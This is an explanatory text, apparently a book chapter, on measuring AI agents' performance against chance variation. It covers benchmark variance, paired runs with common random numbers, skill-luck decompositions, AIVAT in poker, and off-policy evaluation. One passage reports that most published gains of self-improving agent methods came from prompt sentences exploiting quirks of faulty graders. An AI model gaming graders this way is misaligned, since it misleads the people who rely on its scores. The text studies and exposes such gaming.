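Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies by chance alone. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. They ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

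The best and worst of ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At these levels, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the following numbers of runs per agent, again for 5% significance and 80% power:

| True gap | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
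|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Rounding in parallel computation can still change a token, and the rest of the attempt then builds on that token. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of their length.

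These figures come from repeating the same 500 tasks. If a judge wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks also adds chance variation. For an agent that solves 34% of tasks, the score from a single run on 500 randomly chosen tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for such an agent on the fixed set.

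Variation is larger when the agents also try to improve themselves. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that leave a language model's weights unchanged and rewrite its prompts, written skills, memories or scaffold. In each round, the method proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that score higher. The study covers seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 independent runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran most methods eight times for each model and benchmark and evaluated each result 8 or 16 times, so they could estimate τ and σ separately. Here σ refers to one evaluation on the whole test set.

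They found that σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and τ from 0 to 12.3. They also surveyed 171 results in nine papers on such methods, in which the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one run of the method. Detecting a true gap of 3.4 points would take about 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on which of the four benchmarks is used. Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, needs the most. With one run per method, the best of four methods would score highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing, and 51% to 73% of the time on the other three benchmarks.

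Some published gains were far too large to be due to chance, but most of those did not reflect better decisions. For each gain, Zeng and colleagues looked for the instruction that seemed most responsible and gave only that sentence to the original agent. The sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically because it matched a quirk of the grader, such as accepting only one answer format. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A statistical test could not have detected the grading problem, because scores really were higher under the faulty graders and would have been higher in every repetition.

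### The best of many candidates

Anyone who tests many agents and reports the highest score will usually overstate how good the winner is, because the winner was probably also lucky. If all the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score is on average 1.54σ too high among 10 candidates and 2.51σ too high among 100. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a team that ran one agent ten times and published the best run would overstate the agent's success rate by about 2.3 points on average.

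Self-improving agents make this kind of selection in every round. To test how well it works, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate skills for Terminal-Bench tasks and measured each one repeatedly. When they chose between two skills based on one attempt with each, they picked the better one 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better. Skills that made the agent worse made up 30.5% of the candidates and about 62% of those accepted by score. The second figure is so uncertain, however, that selecting by score may have been no worse than selecting at random.

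Errors of this kind accumulate. Two of the methods tracked their own scores, which rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points over eight runs of each method. When Zeng and colleagues retested the same versions with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. The apparent progress came from selecting versions that had scored well by luck. Runs that began with identical agents also diverged, until their true scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

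Zeng and colleagues conclude that good candidates exist but that the methods can't identify them. The evidence that they exist needs the same caution, because it again relies on the highest of many uncertain scores. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best scored 57.5% and the average was 49.2%. With 160 attempts per skill, each score has a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could be expected to score as much as 10 points above the average by chance. Their more careful comparison takes the best skill for each task and subtracts the lead that 100 equally good skills would have shown by luck. This leaves a real but modest difference of about 3.4 points, on ten tasks from one benchmark.

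The simplest remedy is to use one set of runs to choose the winner and new runs to score it. The new runs had no influence on the choice, so their average is unbiased. This also works for a ranking of other people's agents, as long as the judge can still run the top one.

### Giving both agents the same luck

Instead of adding runs, a judge can let both agents face the same chance events. If X and Y are the returns of two agents in the same pair of runs, the variance of their difference is

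Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If both agents' rewards have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The correlation is zero for independent runs. Pairing runs by giving both agents the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers, makes it positive if favourable draws help both agents, so some of the luck cancels out. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 40% of what it would be for independent runs. If detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 62.8 independent runs per agent, it takes 0.4 × 62.8 = 25.1 pairs. Rounding up gives 26 pairs, or 52 runs in total, compared with 126 independent runs.

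If agents A and B both play the rich machine, B has an expected lead of 35 points over 1,000 pulls. In independent runs, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 22. The judge could instead decide in advance whether each arm would pay at each step, and use those outcomes for both agents. A and B would then get the same reward whenever they chose the same arm, which they would do on 59% of steps if they chose independently. The standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 14, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58 between their totals.

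The judge can do better still by drawing a single number between 0 and 1 at each step. The better arm gives a reward if the number is below 0.6, and the worse arm if it is below 0.5. Each arm keeps its reward rate, but the two differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This reduces the standard deviation to about 6, so B's expected lead of 35 points is clear in a single pair of runs.

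How much pairing can help depends on how much of the variation comes from the environment. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, splits the variance of an agent's reward on a task into a part that the environment's chance events explain, σ²(env), and the rest, σ²(pol). The luck share is

λ = σ²(env) / (σ²(env) + σ²(pol))

Pairing two runs of the same policy gives them a correlation equal to the luck share, λ, so it multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − λ. Sakib measured λ for a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong. The model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks under each of eight fixed schedules of faults. λ was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 after it. When λ is 0.5, a judge needs half as many pairs as they would need independent runs of each agent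 for the same precision. Pairing may help less when comparing two different policies, because a fault that ruins one agent's attempt may not affect the other's.

The name "luck share" can mislead because the remainder includes more than skill. It also includes randomness in the agent's own choices, which pairing doesn't remove, and cases where the same fault does more or less damage depending on what the agent was doing.

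Pairing makes estimates of an agent's average reward worse, because runs that share one schedule of faults also share its good or bad luck. G such runs estimate that average only as precisely as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent runs, where λ is the share of the variance in reward that comes from the schedule. If λ is 0.5, eight runs are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A judge who wants to know both the gap between the agents and their average level therefore needs many different schedules.

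It is also unclear whether pairing helps an agent learn. In the training method Sakib used, the model attempts a task several times and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from attempts that did better than the group average. Giving every attempt in a group the same faults makes these comparisons fairer, but Sakib gives an example in which it reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% and more than doubles the variance of the resulting updates. When Sakib measured the updates on a real model, their variance fell by 21% to 63%. Even so, paired training missed both of the targets for faster learning that Sakib had registered before most of the runs. When tool calls failed, the paired agents did better on average, but in one of the three pairs of training runs the unpaired agent did slightly better. When the grader made random errors, the difference was close to zero. The experiment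 used only one small model and three runs per condition, so it can't rule out a benefit.

### Keeping the draws aligned

The usual way to pair simulated runs is to start them with the same seed. The random number generator then produces the same list of numbers in both runs, and the program takes the next number on the list whenever a chance event occurs. The pairing stops working once one agent does something that requires an extra draw, because every later chance event in its run then gets a different number from the one it gets in the other run.

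*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. The program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected. If so, it uses the second to set that person's incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program doesn't need an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2's infection instead. Person 2 may therefore become infected in one run but not the other, even though the vaccine has no effect on person 2 in the model.

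Each run is still a valid simulation, and averages over many seeds are still correct. But the pairing no longer reliably reduces the variance, and can even increase it if the misaligned draws happen to be negatively correlated. The difference between two runs with the same seed also no longer shows what would have happened to the same person or agent under another choice. Sharing only the beginning of a run does not help much either. Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of training runs with the same network and initial experience but left the remaining randomness independent, and found almost no correlation between the scores.

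The repair is to attach each random number to an event instead of a position on a list. Buffalo and colleagues compute every draw as

U(e) = g(seed, name of event e)

where g is a function that turns its inputs into a number that behaves like a random one. The draw for "infection, person 2" is then the same whether or not person 1 fell ill. If an event never happens in one run, the program simply doesn't compute its number, and all other draws stay as they were. Sakib used this method in the back-office simulation. The name of an event there consists of the tool, the record it is used on and how often the agent has already made that call, so two agents that check the same order for the second time meet the same fault even if one of them took a detour first.

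The judge has to decide what counts as the same event, and no program can settle this automatically. In the bandit example, a draw could be named as the left arm at step 57 or as the tenth pull of the left arm. With the first choice, two agents that pull the same arm at the same step get the same reward. With the second, they see the same sequence of results from each arm, whenever they pull it. Both are legitimate, but they hold different things fixed and produce different correlations. A name also has to be specific enough to distinguish separate events. If the name of a daily infection event left out the day, a person would get the same number every day. And the name must not include anything the agent can influence, such as its current wealth, since the draws would then stop matching once the agents' wealth differed.

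Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo check for finding misaligned random draws. The modeller adds a vaccine with zero efficacy, which requires an extra draw but changes nothing else. If the results differ from those without the vaccine, the simulation has assigned different random numbers to the same events. For agents, a judge could run one policy twice, adding an unused random draw to the second run. Every reward should be identical. A scripted agent suits this test better than a language model, whose output varies even at temperature zero. The draws could still be misaligned if the rewards match, because a mismatch may not have affected the rewards in that run.

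To pair runs, a judge must control the environment's chance events while the agents are running. A judge who has only finished records must instead calculate the effect of luck and subtract it, as the next section explains.

### When agents affect each other's results

Everything so far assumes that one agent's return does not depend on what the other agent does. This assumption can fail when the agents share an environment or a pool of data. Statisticians call this problem interference, and more repetitions don't solve it.

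Suppose one agent plays the rich machine with explore-first, trying each arm 100 times, and writes its results into a shared log. A second agent does no exploring. It reads the log after those 200 trial pulls and uses all 1,000 of its own pulls on the arm that paid more. The first agent's expected regret is 16 and the second's is 8. With enough runs, a judge can be as certain as they like that the second agent does better. But its advantage comes from the first agent's exploration. With an empty log, it would have to guess, and its expected regret would be 50.

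Vaccines protect both the people who receive them and others whom those people would have infected, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same town understates the vaccine's effect. Comparing towns with and without a vaccination programme avoids this, but each town then counts as one observation, however many people live in it. Similarly, ten trading agents in one simulated market are closer to one observation than to ten, because they face the same price movements and also influence those prices.

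The cleanest solution is to give each agent its own copy of the environment and its own log. Some tests of language-model agents do this by starting each agent from the same saved state of a business. If competition is part of the task, the judge can keep the other competitors fixed, insert one agent at a time and compare the results. This measures how well each agent does against those particular competitors, which count as part of its circumstances.

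Results from a shared environment don't show how agents would score if they all used the winning procedure. Suppose two agents compete for 100 points, and the faster one takes 80 of them. Even if this 60-point gap appears in every repetition, two copies of the faster agent would average 50 points each, as would two copies of the slower one.

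## Separating mistakes from luck in a finished record

A judge who knows how the environment works, including the average return of the options the agent rejected, can split the return in a finished record exactly into three parts: what the circumstances offered, what the agent's choices lost, and what chance added or took away.

### The exact split

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return an agent can get from situation s onwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, so that V*(s) is Q* for the best action. For each step t, define

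value lost: ℓₜ = V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

luck: uₜ = rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

The value lost is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Luck is the agent's reward plus the discounted value of its new state, rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁), minus the average of that sum for the action it took. That average is Q*(s, a) by definition, so luck averages zero whatever the agent does.

Subtracting one line from the other gives

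rₜ = V*(sₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁) − ℓₜ + uₜ

Now multiply by γᵗ and add up all the steps. The term −γV*(s₁) from step 0 cancels the term +γV*(s₁) from step 1, and so on down the line. Nothing is left to earn after the last step, so only the starting value remains:

G = V*(s₀) − Σ γᵗℓₜ + Σ γᵗuₜ

Suppose an agent runs a delivery van for three days, and each day's points count equally. A sound van earns 10 points a day with a normal load and 14 with a heavy one, but each heavy load has a 50% chance of leaving the van worn. A worn van earns 4 points a day, or the agent can spend a day repairing it and earn nothing.

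We can calculate the values by working backwards from day 3. Wear no longer matters on that day, so a sound van is worth 14 and a worn one 4. On day 2, a normal load is worth 10 + 14 = 24 and a heavy one 14 + 9 = 23, where 9 is the average of 14 and 4. With a worn van, repairing is worth 14 and driving on is worth 8. On day 1, a normal load is worth 10 + 24 = 34 and a heavy one 14 + 19 = 33.

Suppose the agent takes a heavy load on day 1, the van wears out, and the agent never repairs it:

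| Day | Choice | Reward | Value lost | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy load | 14 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | Drives the worn van | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Drives the worn van | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 22 is 34 − 7 − 5, so the agent lost 7 points to mistakes and 5 to bad luck. Another agent takes a heavy load every day, and its van doesn't break down. It earns 42, which is 34 − 2 + 10, so it lost 2 points to mistakes and gained 10 from good luck. An agent that made no mistakes would have taken two normal loads and then a heavy one for a guaranteed 34, so the second agent earned more than that with worse decisions.

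In a bandit problem, regret is the expected total value lost. If the two agents from the first section score exactly their expected totals, with their expected shares of better pulls, A's 560 is the 600 expected from perfect play on its machine minus a regret of 40, and B's 490 is 500 minus 10. A's lead of 70 then combines a 100-point advantage from its machine with a 30-point disadvantage from its choices. This split compares each agent with perfect play on its own machine, so it needs no swaps, whereas the earlier splits depended on their order. It can't predict how either agent would do on the other machine.

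### What the agent could have known

Losing value is a mistake only if the agent had the information to avoid it. The judge can account for this in the split by letting s stand for everything the agent knew, including how likely it considered each possible environment. V* is then the value of the best policy for an agent with that information.

Take the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 per step and an unknown arm that is equally likely to be good, paying 1 with probability 0.6, or dead. With γ = 0.9, the best policy gives up on the arm after one failure. Suppose the arm is good but fails on its first pull. The agent's return is 4.5, and there are two ways to split it:

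with the arm's true rate known: 4.5 = 6 − 0.9 − 0.6

with only the agent's information: 4.5 = 5.07 − 0 − 0.57

The first line records a loss of 0.9 because the agent left the better arm. The second records no loss because leaving was the right choice given what the agent had seen. Both lines are correct, but only the second can show a flaw in how the agent decides.

### Measuring an agent against its own habits

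Computing V* requires solving the environment, which is often impossible. The decomposition by Pan and Schölkopf uses the value function of an ordinary policy π instead. V^π(s) is the expected return from following π from s onwards. The advantage A^π(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a first and then follow π. Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second player whose moves determine the next situation, and write B^π for the advantage of nature's move. The same cancellation gives

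G = V^π(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(A^π(sₜ, aₜ) + γB^π(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁))

They call the A terms skill and the B terms luck. Their formula uses the average reward for each action, so it needs another term when payoffs are random. The u above already includes that term.

"Skill" is a misleading name when π is the agent's own policy. The agent that earned 22 always takes heavy loads when it can and never repairs the van. The expected return of this policy is 29.5. The agent always does what its policy prescribes, so every A term is zero, and the split is

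22 = 29.5 + 0 − 7.5

The account no longer shows any mistakes, because the starting value now includes the policy's shortfall from the best possible 34 and everything else counts as bad luck.

If the agent instead repaired a worn van half the time, that van would be worth 11 on day 2, so repairing would count as +3 and driving on as −3. The A terms average zero over the policy's own choices in every situation. They can therefore show which of an agent's choices were better than its usual ones, but not that the policy is bad. For that, the judge needs a better policy as the reference. With the optimal policy, the A terms become −ℓ, giving the original split again. The van policy's 4.5-point shortfall is then its average lost value, which is 1 on day 1 plus either 1 or 6 on day 2, with equal probability.

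Pan and Schölkopf also estimate the three functions from records. They fit V, A and B together so that their sum matches the observed returns, with A averaging zero under the chosen policy and B averaging zero under the environment's probabilities. They prove that the true functions fit best, and that no others fit equally well if the records come from a policy that can reach every possible transition. The method can be used without knowing what that policy was. The condition on B is hard to enforce because the environment's probabilities are usually unknown. Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate neural network to approximate them, which made the method slower and added settings to tune.

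The method was tested on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 seeds. In the games without chance events, including the luck term made no difference. In the games with chance events, agents trained with both terms did best, followed by agents trained without the luck term, and then agents trained with neither. These results show that the terms help an agent learn, but they are only indirect evidence that the estimated luck in any particular run is accurate.

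### Why a poor estimate can still remove luck

The cancellation works for any function v in place of V*, however wrong, so we can't conclude that v is right because the three parts add up to the return. But the luck terms average zero for any v fixed in advance, as long as the judge uses the true probabilities of the chance events, so the judge can subtract them from the return without changing its average.

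The agent that always chooses heavy loads and never repairs earns 42, 32 or 22 points, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If the judge believes that a sound van is worth d points more than a worn one after day 1 or day 2, the judge subtracts d/2 whenever the van stays sound through a heavy load on those days and adds d/2 whenever the load wears it.

| Assumed difference d | Adjusted totals | Mean | Standard deviation |
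|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 42, 32, 22 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 36, 32, 25 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 32, 32, 27 | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| −6 | 48, 32, 19 | 29.5 | 11.9 |

Even a judge who thinks a worn van is better than a sound one gets the right mean, but the bad estimate makes the standard deviation larger.

### AIVAT

Poker researchers have relied on this property because matches against people are slow and the cards add a lot of noise. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

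Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that removes more of the luck than earlier ones did. It starts from the chips won or lost in a hand and adjusts them in three ways:

1. For each chance event, such as a card dealt, the judge adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimated value of the card that did. An older method, MIVAT, makes only this correction.
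2. The judge does the same for the choices of any player whose strategy is known. Good poker players randomize, so part of their result depends on which action they happened to pick. Suppose a program calls 60% of the time and folds 40% of the time, and the judge values a call at 5 and a fold at −2. The average is 2.2, so the correction is −2.8 after a call and +4.2 after a fold. These average zero, because 0.6 × (−2.8) + 0.4 × 4.2 = 0.
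3. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, and would have acted the same way if the program had held other cards and made the same bets. The judge therefore averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to have bet as it did with each of them.

Burch and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased for any fixed value estimate, so a player can't look better on average by adapting to the evaluation method.

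The second correction removes an estimate of what Pan and Schölkopf call skill, because AIVAT measures the expected return of a whole strategy, and whether the program happened to call or fold this time is noise for that purpose. If the program calls too often, its AIVAT score will be lower, but the judge can't tell from the score which mistake lowered it.

In a million hands of a program playing itself, the standard deviation of the result fell as follows:

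| Method | Standard deviation (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| Plain result | 25.96 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 |
| MIVAT plus averaging over private cards | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

A standard deviation 3.2 times smaller reduces the required number of hands by a factor of about ten. The value estimates were crude because they came from a heavily simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish between most card situations.

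Better estimates help much more. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% with nearly perfect estimates. When they replaced one player with an agent that called or raised at random, the estimates were less accurate and the reduction was at most 75%. In that test, correcting for both players' choices left more noise than correcting only for the stronger player's. Additional corrections don't bias the average, but they can increase the spread if the estimates they use are wrong.

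### What AIVAT did for poker matches

AIVAT greatly reduced the uncertainty in the evaluation of DeepStack, a program that played 33 professionals in late 2016. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 by plain counting and 486 ± 40 with AIVAT. Narrowing the interval that much without AIVAT would have taken about thirty times as many hands. Eleven players finished their full 3,000 hands, and with AIVAT, DeepStack's win was statistically significant against ten of them.

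Libratus, which beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, used mirrored hands instead. Two people in separate rooms played opposite sides of the same deals, so cards that favored the program in one room favored its opponent in the other. This is a form of the paired runs in the previous section. Schmid considers the improvement modest because mirroring doesn't remove the luck in the players' random choices and two hands yield only one measurement.

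AIVAT changed the sign of the result for Pluribus, a program that plays six-player poker. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT adjusted this to a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. The two figures are compatible because the unadjusted result is so uncertain. However, the claim that Pluribus was better than the professionals depends on the adjustment, and 48 is only 1.9 standard errors above zero. If Pluribus were no better than its opponents, chance would produce a result at least this good about 3% of the time.

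### Value estimates chosen after the match

AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the judge fixes the value estimate before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show how badly the method can fail otherwise. Using the published Pluribus hands, they gave the value estimate a separate adjustable number for every situation that came up. They did not have Pluribus's strategy, so they corrected only for the cards.

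When Kim and Sandholm adjusted these numbers to make the results as consistent as possible, all 14 players appeared to have won more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Poker players consider a win rate of 100 immense, and the 14 players can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm then adjusted the numbers to support chosen conclusions. Using the same hands, they produced overwhelming statistical evidence that each player was winning and also that the same player was losing.

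In the van example, the adjusted total after a single run in which the van wore out on day 1 is 22 + d/2, so a judge who then picks d = 1,000 can report 522 points. Choosing d after the run avoids the risk of having to subtract points. If the judge had fixed d = 1,000 beforehand, the van would have been as likely to survive day 1 as to wear out, and if it had survived, the judge would have had to subtract 500 points.

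An established way to build a value estimate is to minimize the variance in existing data, so it is tempting to use the same hands that the judge wants to evaluate. Doing so invalidates the proof. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, and they stress that the original Pluribus result was correct.

They also propose giving less weight to hands where the value estimate is uncertain. In their test, which used separate hands for fitting and evaluation, this reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. That figure overstates the benefit, because the plain results had a standard error of 88, and the saving compared with those is about 27%. The weighting can also introduce bias, which they estimated at 3 thousandths of a big blind.

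### How much of a game is luck

Instead of correcting individual results, a judge might want one number for how much luck matters in a game. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, split the variance of the result Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | chance]) + E[Var(Y | chance)]

Here "chance" means all the cards in a hand. The first part measures how much the average result changes from one set of cards to another. Cloud and Laber used a neural network to estimate this part from about 150,000 hands that people and a test program played against DeepStack. For most players, it was between 0% and 2% of the total variance.

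This doesn't mean that poker is 98% skill, and Cloud and Laber also reject that reading. The measure misses luck whose effect depends on what the players do, and it counts the players' own randomness as something other than chance. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors at random against a machine that also plays at random. Your average result is zero whatever the machine picks, so the share of chance by this measure is zero, even though the machine's pick decides whether you win once you have chosen.

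The amount of variance removed depends heavily on how luck is measured. MIVAT accounts for the bets made so far when it estimates the effect of each card, and this correction removed about a third of the variance in the self-play test by Burch and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but the bets are relevant because a card that has little effect on average can change the result substantially when the pot is large.

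### Whether the other arm would have paid

So far, luck has meant a difference from an average. People often ask more specifically whether the agent would have won this time if it had chosen differently. Courts ask a similar question in malpractice cases, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error.

Suppose two arms each pay half the time. An agent pulls the left arm and gets nothing. Let c be the probability that the right arm would have paid. The following table gives the probability of each combination:

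| | Right would pay | Right would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Left pays | (1 − c)/2 | c/2 |
| Left does not pay | c/2 | (1 − c)/2 |

Each row and each column adds up to a half for every c from 0 to 1, so both arms always have the correct payoff rate. The agent sees only one arm per step, so it can never observe a combination. All values of c therefore predict the same data, and neither more pulls nor a randomized experiment can tell them apart.

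Each value of c describes a possible machine. If a single coin toss makes both arms pay or neither, c is 0. If each arm has its own coin, c is 0.5. If a single coin makes the left arm pay on heads and the right arm on tails, c is 1. A simulator that ties its random draws to named events fixes c by construction, but determining c for a real machine requires knowing how it works inside.

If the arms have different rates, the data do narrow the range of probabilities that the other arm would have paid. On the rich machine, suppose the agent pulls the worse arm, which pays with probability 0.5, and loses. The better arm pays with probability 0.6, so on at least 10% of all steps it would pay when the worse arm would not. The worse arm fails on half of all steps, so the probability that the better arm would have paid is at least 0.1/0.5 = 20%, and it could be as high as 100%.

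The value lost in the three-part split avoids this problem because it compares averages. Pulling the worse arm loses 0.1 points on average under all of these possibilities, so a judge can call the pull a mistake without knowing whether it lowered the agent's reward on this occasion.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives a definite answer because it describes every variable as a function of its causes and some independent noise. To find out what would have happened under a different action, a judge infers from the actual outcome what the noise could have been, changes the action, and then computes the outcome again with the same noise. The three coin-toss machines are simple models of this kind, and they give different answers because their noise works differently.

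One way to choose between models is to assume monotonicity, which means that an action that makes success more likely on average never turns a success into a failure. This assumption gives the lowest probability in the range, which is 20% for the losing pull on the rich machine and 0 for two equally good arms. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call such assumptions plausible but untestable.

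Monotonicity covers only two outcomes, such as success and failure. For more than two, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, another action could have led to outcome j only if switching to that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In their example, four next states have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second one occurs. A different action would have given them probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Counterfactual stability rules out a model that fits these numbers but implies that the third state would have followed, because the different action makes the third state less likely and leaves the second state's probability unchanged.

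To satisfy the condition, Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model. For each possible outcome j, it draws an independent random number gⱼ = −ln(−ln Uⱼ), where Uⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

ln pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is its probability under the chosen action. This reproduces the correct probabilities. For a counterfactual, the judge draws values of gⱼ that are compatible with what happened, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and looks for the largest value again.

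If the two actions have identical probabilities, the Gumbel-max model implies that the other action would certainly have lost too. That seems reasonable for two similar drugs given to the same patient, because the patient's condition probably decides much of the outcome. It is wrong for two slot machine arms with separate mechanisms, because c is then 0.5. The model is convenient, but a judge needs a reason to believe that it fits the case.

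Oberst and Sontag use a counterfactual model to find cases worth reviewing. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a policy trained on 1,000 patient records appeared to do better than the simulated physicians but was worse. The counterfactual model overestimated the policy's average performance just as much, but it also identified individual patients who had died and who, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. Checking one of these records showed that the prediction was false. The policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the training data left out blood sugar.

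### Dividing the blame among several agents

When several agents contribute to a result, the three-part split attributes to each agent the value lost through its own choices. Suppose one agent chooses the van's loads and another decides on repairs. The run that earned 22 points fell 12 short of 34. The loader's heavy load on day 1 lost 1 of those 12 points, the repairer's failure to repair the van lost 6, and bad luck accounted for the other 5.

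Counterfactuals give a different answer. They need no assumption about noise here, because the alternatives all have certain results:

| What changes | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 |
| The repairer repairs the van on day 2 | 28 |
| The loader chooses the best loads | 34 |
| Both | 34 |

Correcting the loader alone recovers 12 points and correcting the repairer alone recovers 6, for a total of 18, but only 12 points are missing. The Shapley value averages the gain from each correction over the two orders in which they can be made, which assigns 9 points to the loader and 3 to the repairer.

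The loader gets most of the blame in the counterfactual account because its choice had a bad result. It gets little in the three-part split, because a heavy load was only slightly worse on average and the loader couldn't know that the van would wear out. The three-part split is better for judging how the agents decide, while the counterfactual account is closer to what a court needs when it asks who caused a loss.

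The three-part split also assumes that everyone chooses well from then on. If the loader knows that the repairer never repairs anything, a heavy load on day 1 is worth 14 + (24 + 8)/2 = 30 instead of 33. The loader's mistake then loses 4 points instead of 1, and bad luck accounts for the other 8. The repairer's habit is now part of the loader's circumstances, so its failure to repair no longer counts as a mistake. To hold both agents responsible, a judge has to evaluate each one separately, and the points attributed to their mistakes may not add up to the points lost.

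## Judging a procedure from another agent's records

A judge sometimes has records from one agent and wants to know how a different agent would have done in its place. Running the second agent may be expensive, or dangerous if its actions are medical treatments. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate what one policy, the target policy, would earn, using only records from another, the logging policy. The logging agent's total reward can't be used as the estimate because it reflects that agent's choices. But the records also show what each choice earned, so the judge can reweight those results to match how often the target policy would make each choice.

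### Importance weighting

Suppose a logging policy pulls arm 1 of a slot machine 80% of the time and arm 2 the other 20%. In 1,000 pulls, it wins 480 times out of 800 on arm 1 and 100 times out of 200 on arm 2, an average of 0.58 points per pull. The target policy reverses the shares, pulling arm 1 20% of the time and arm 2 80% of the time. Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by

ρ = π(a) / π₀(a)

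where π(a) is the target policy's probability of taking the logged action and π₀(a) is the logging policy's. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for arm 1 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for arm 2, so the estimate for the target policy is

(480 × 0.25 + 100 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.52

On average, an action with probability π₀ makes up a share π₀ of the log, and multiplying by π/π₀ turns that share into π. The estimate is therefore unbiased. The judge needs to know only the two policies' probabilities, not how the machine works.

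The estimate is less precise than 1,000 pulls by the target policy would be, because 200 pulls of arm 2 contribute 400 of the 520 weighted points. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σρ)² / Σρ², which here is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308 pulls.

A judge can often do better by estimating the logging probabilities from the log, even when the true ones are known. Suppose the log contains 820 pulls of arm 1 with 492 wins and 180 pulls of arm 2 with 90 wins. The true probabilities give an estimate of 0.483, which is too low because arm 2 came up less often than expected. Using the observed shares of 82% and 18% corrects for this and gives 0.52 again. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) shows that estimating the probabilities reduces the variance in large samples but adds a bias in small samples that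 grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### The cost of length

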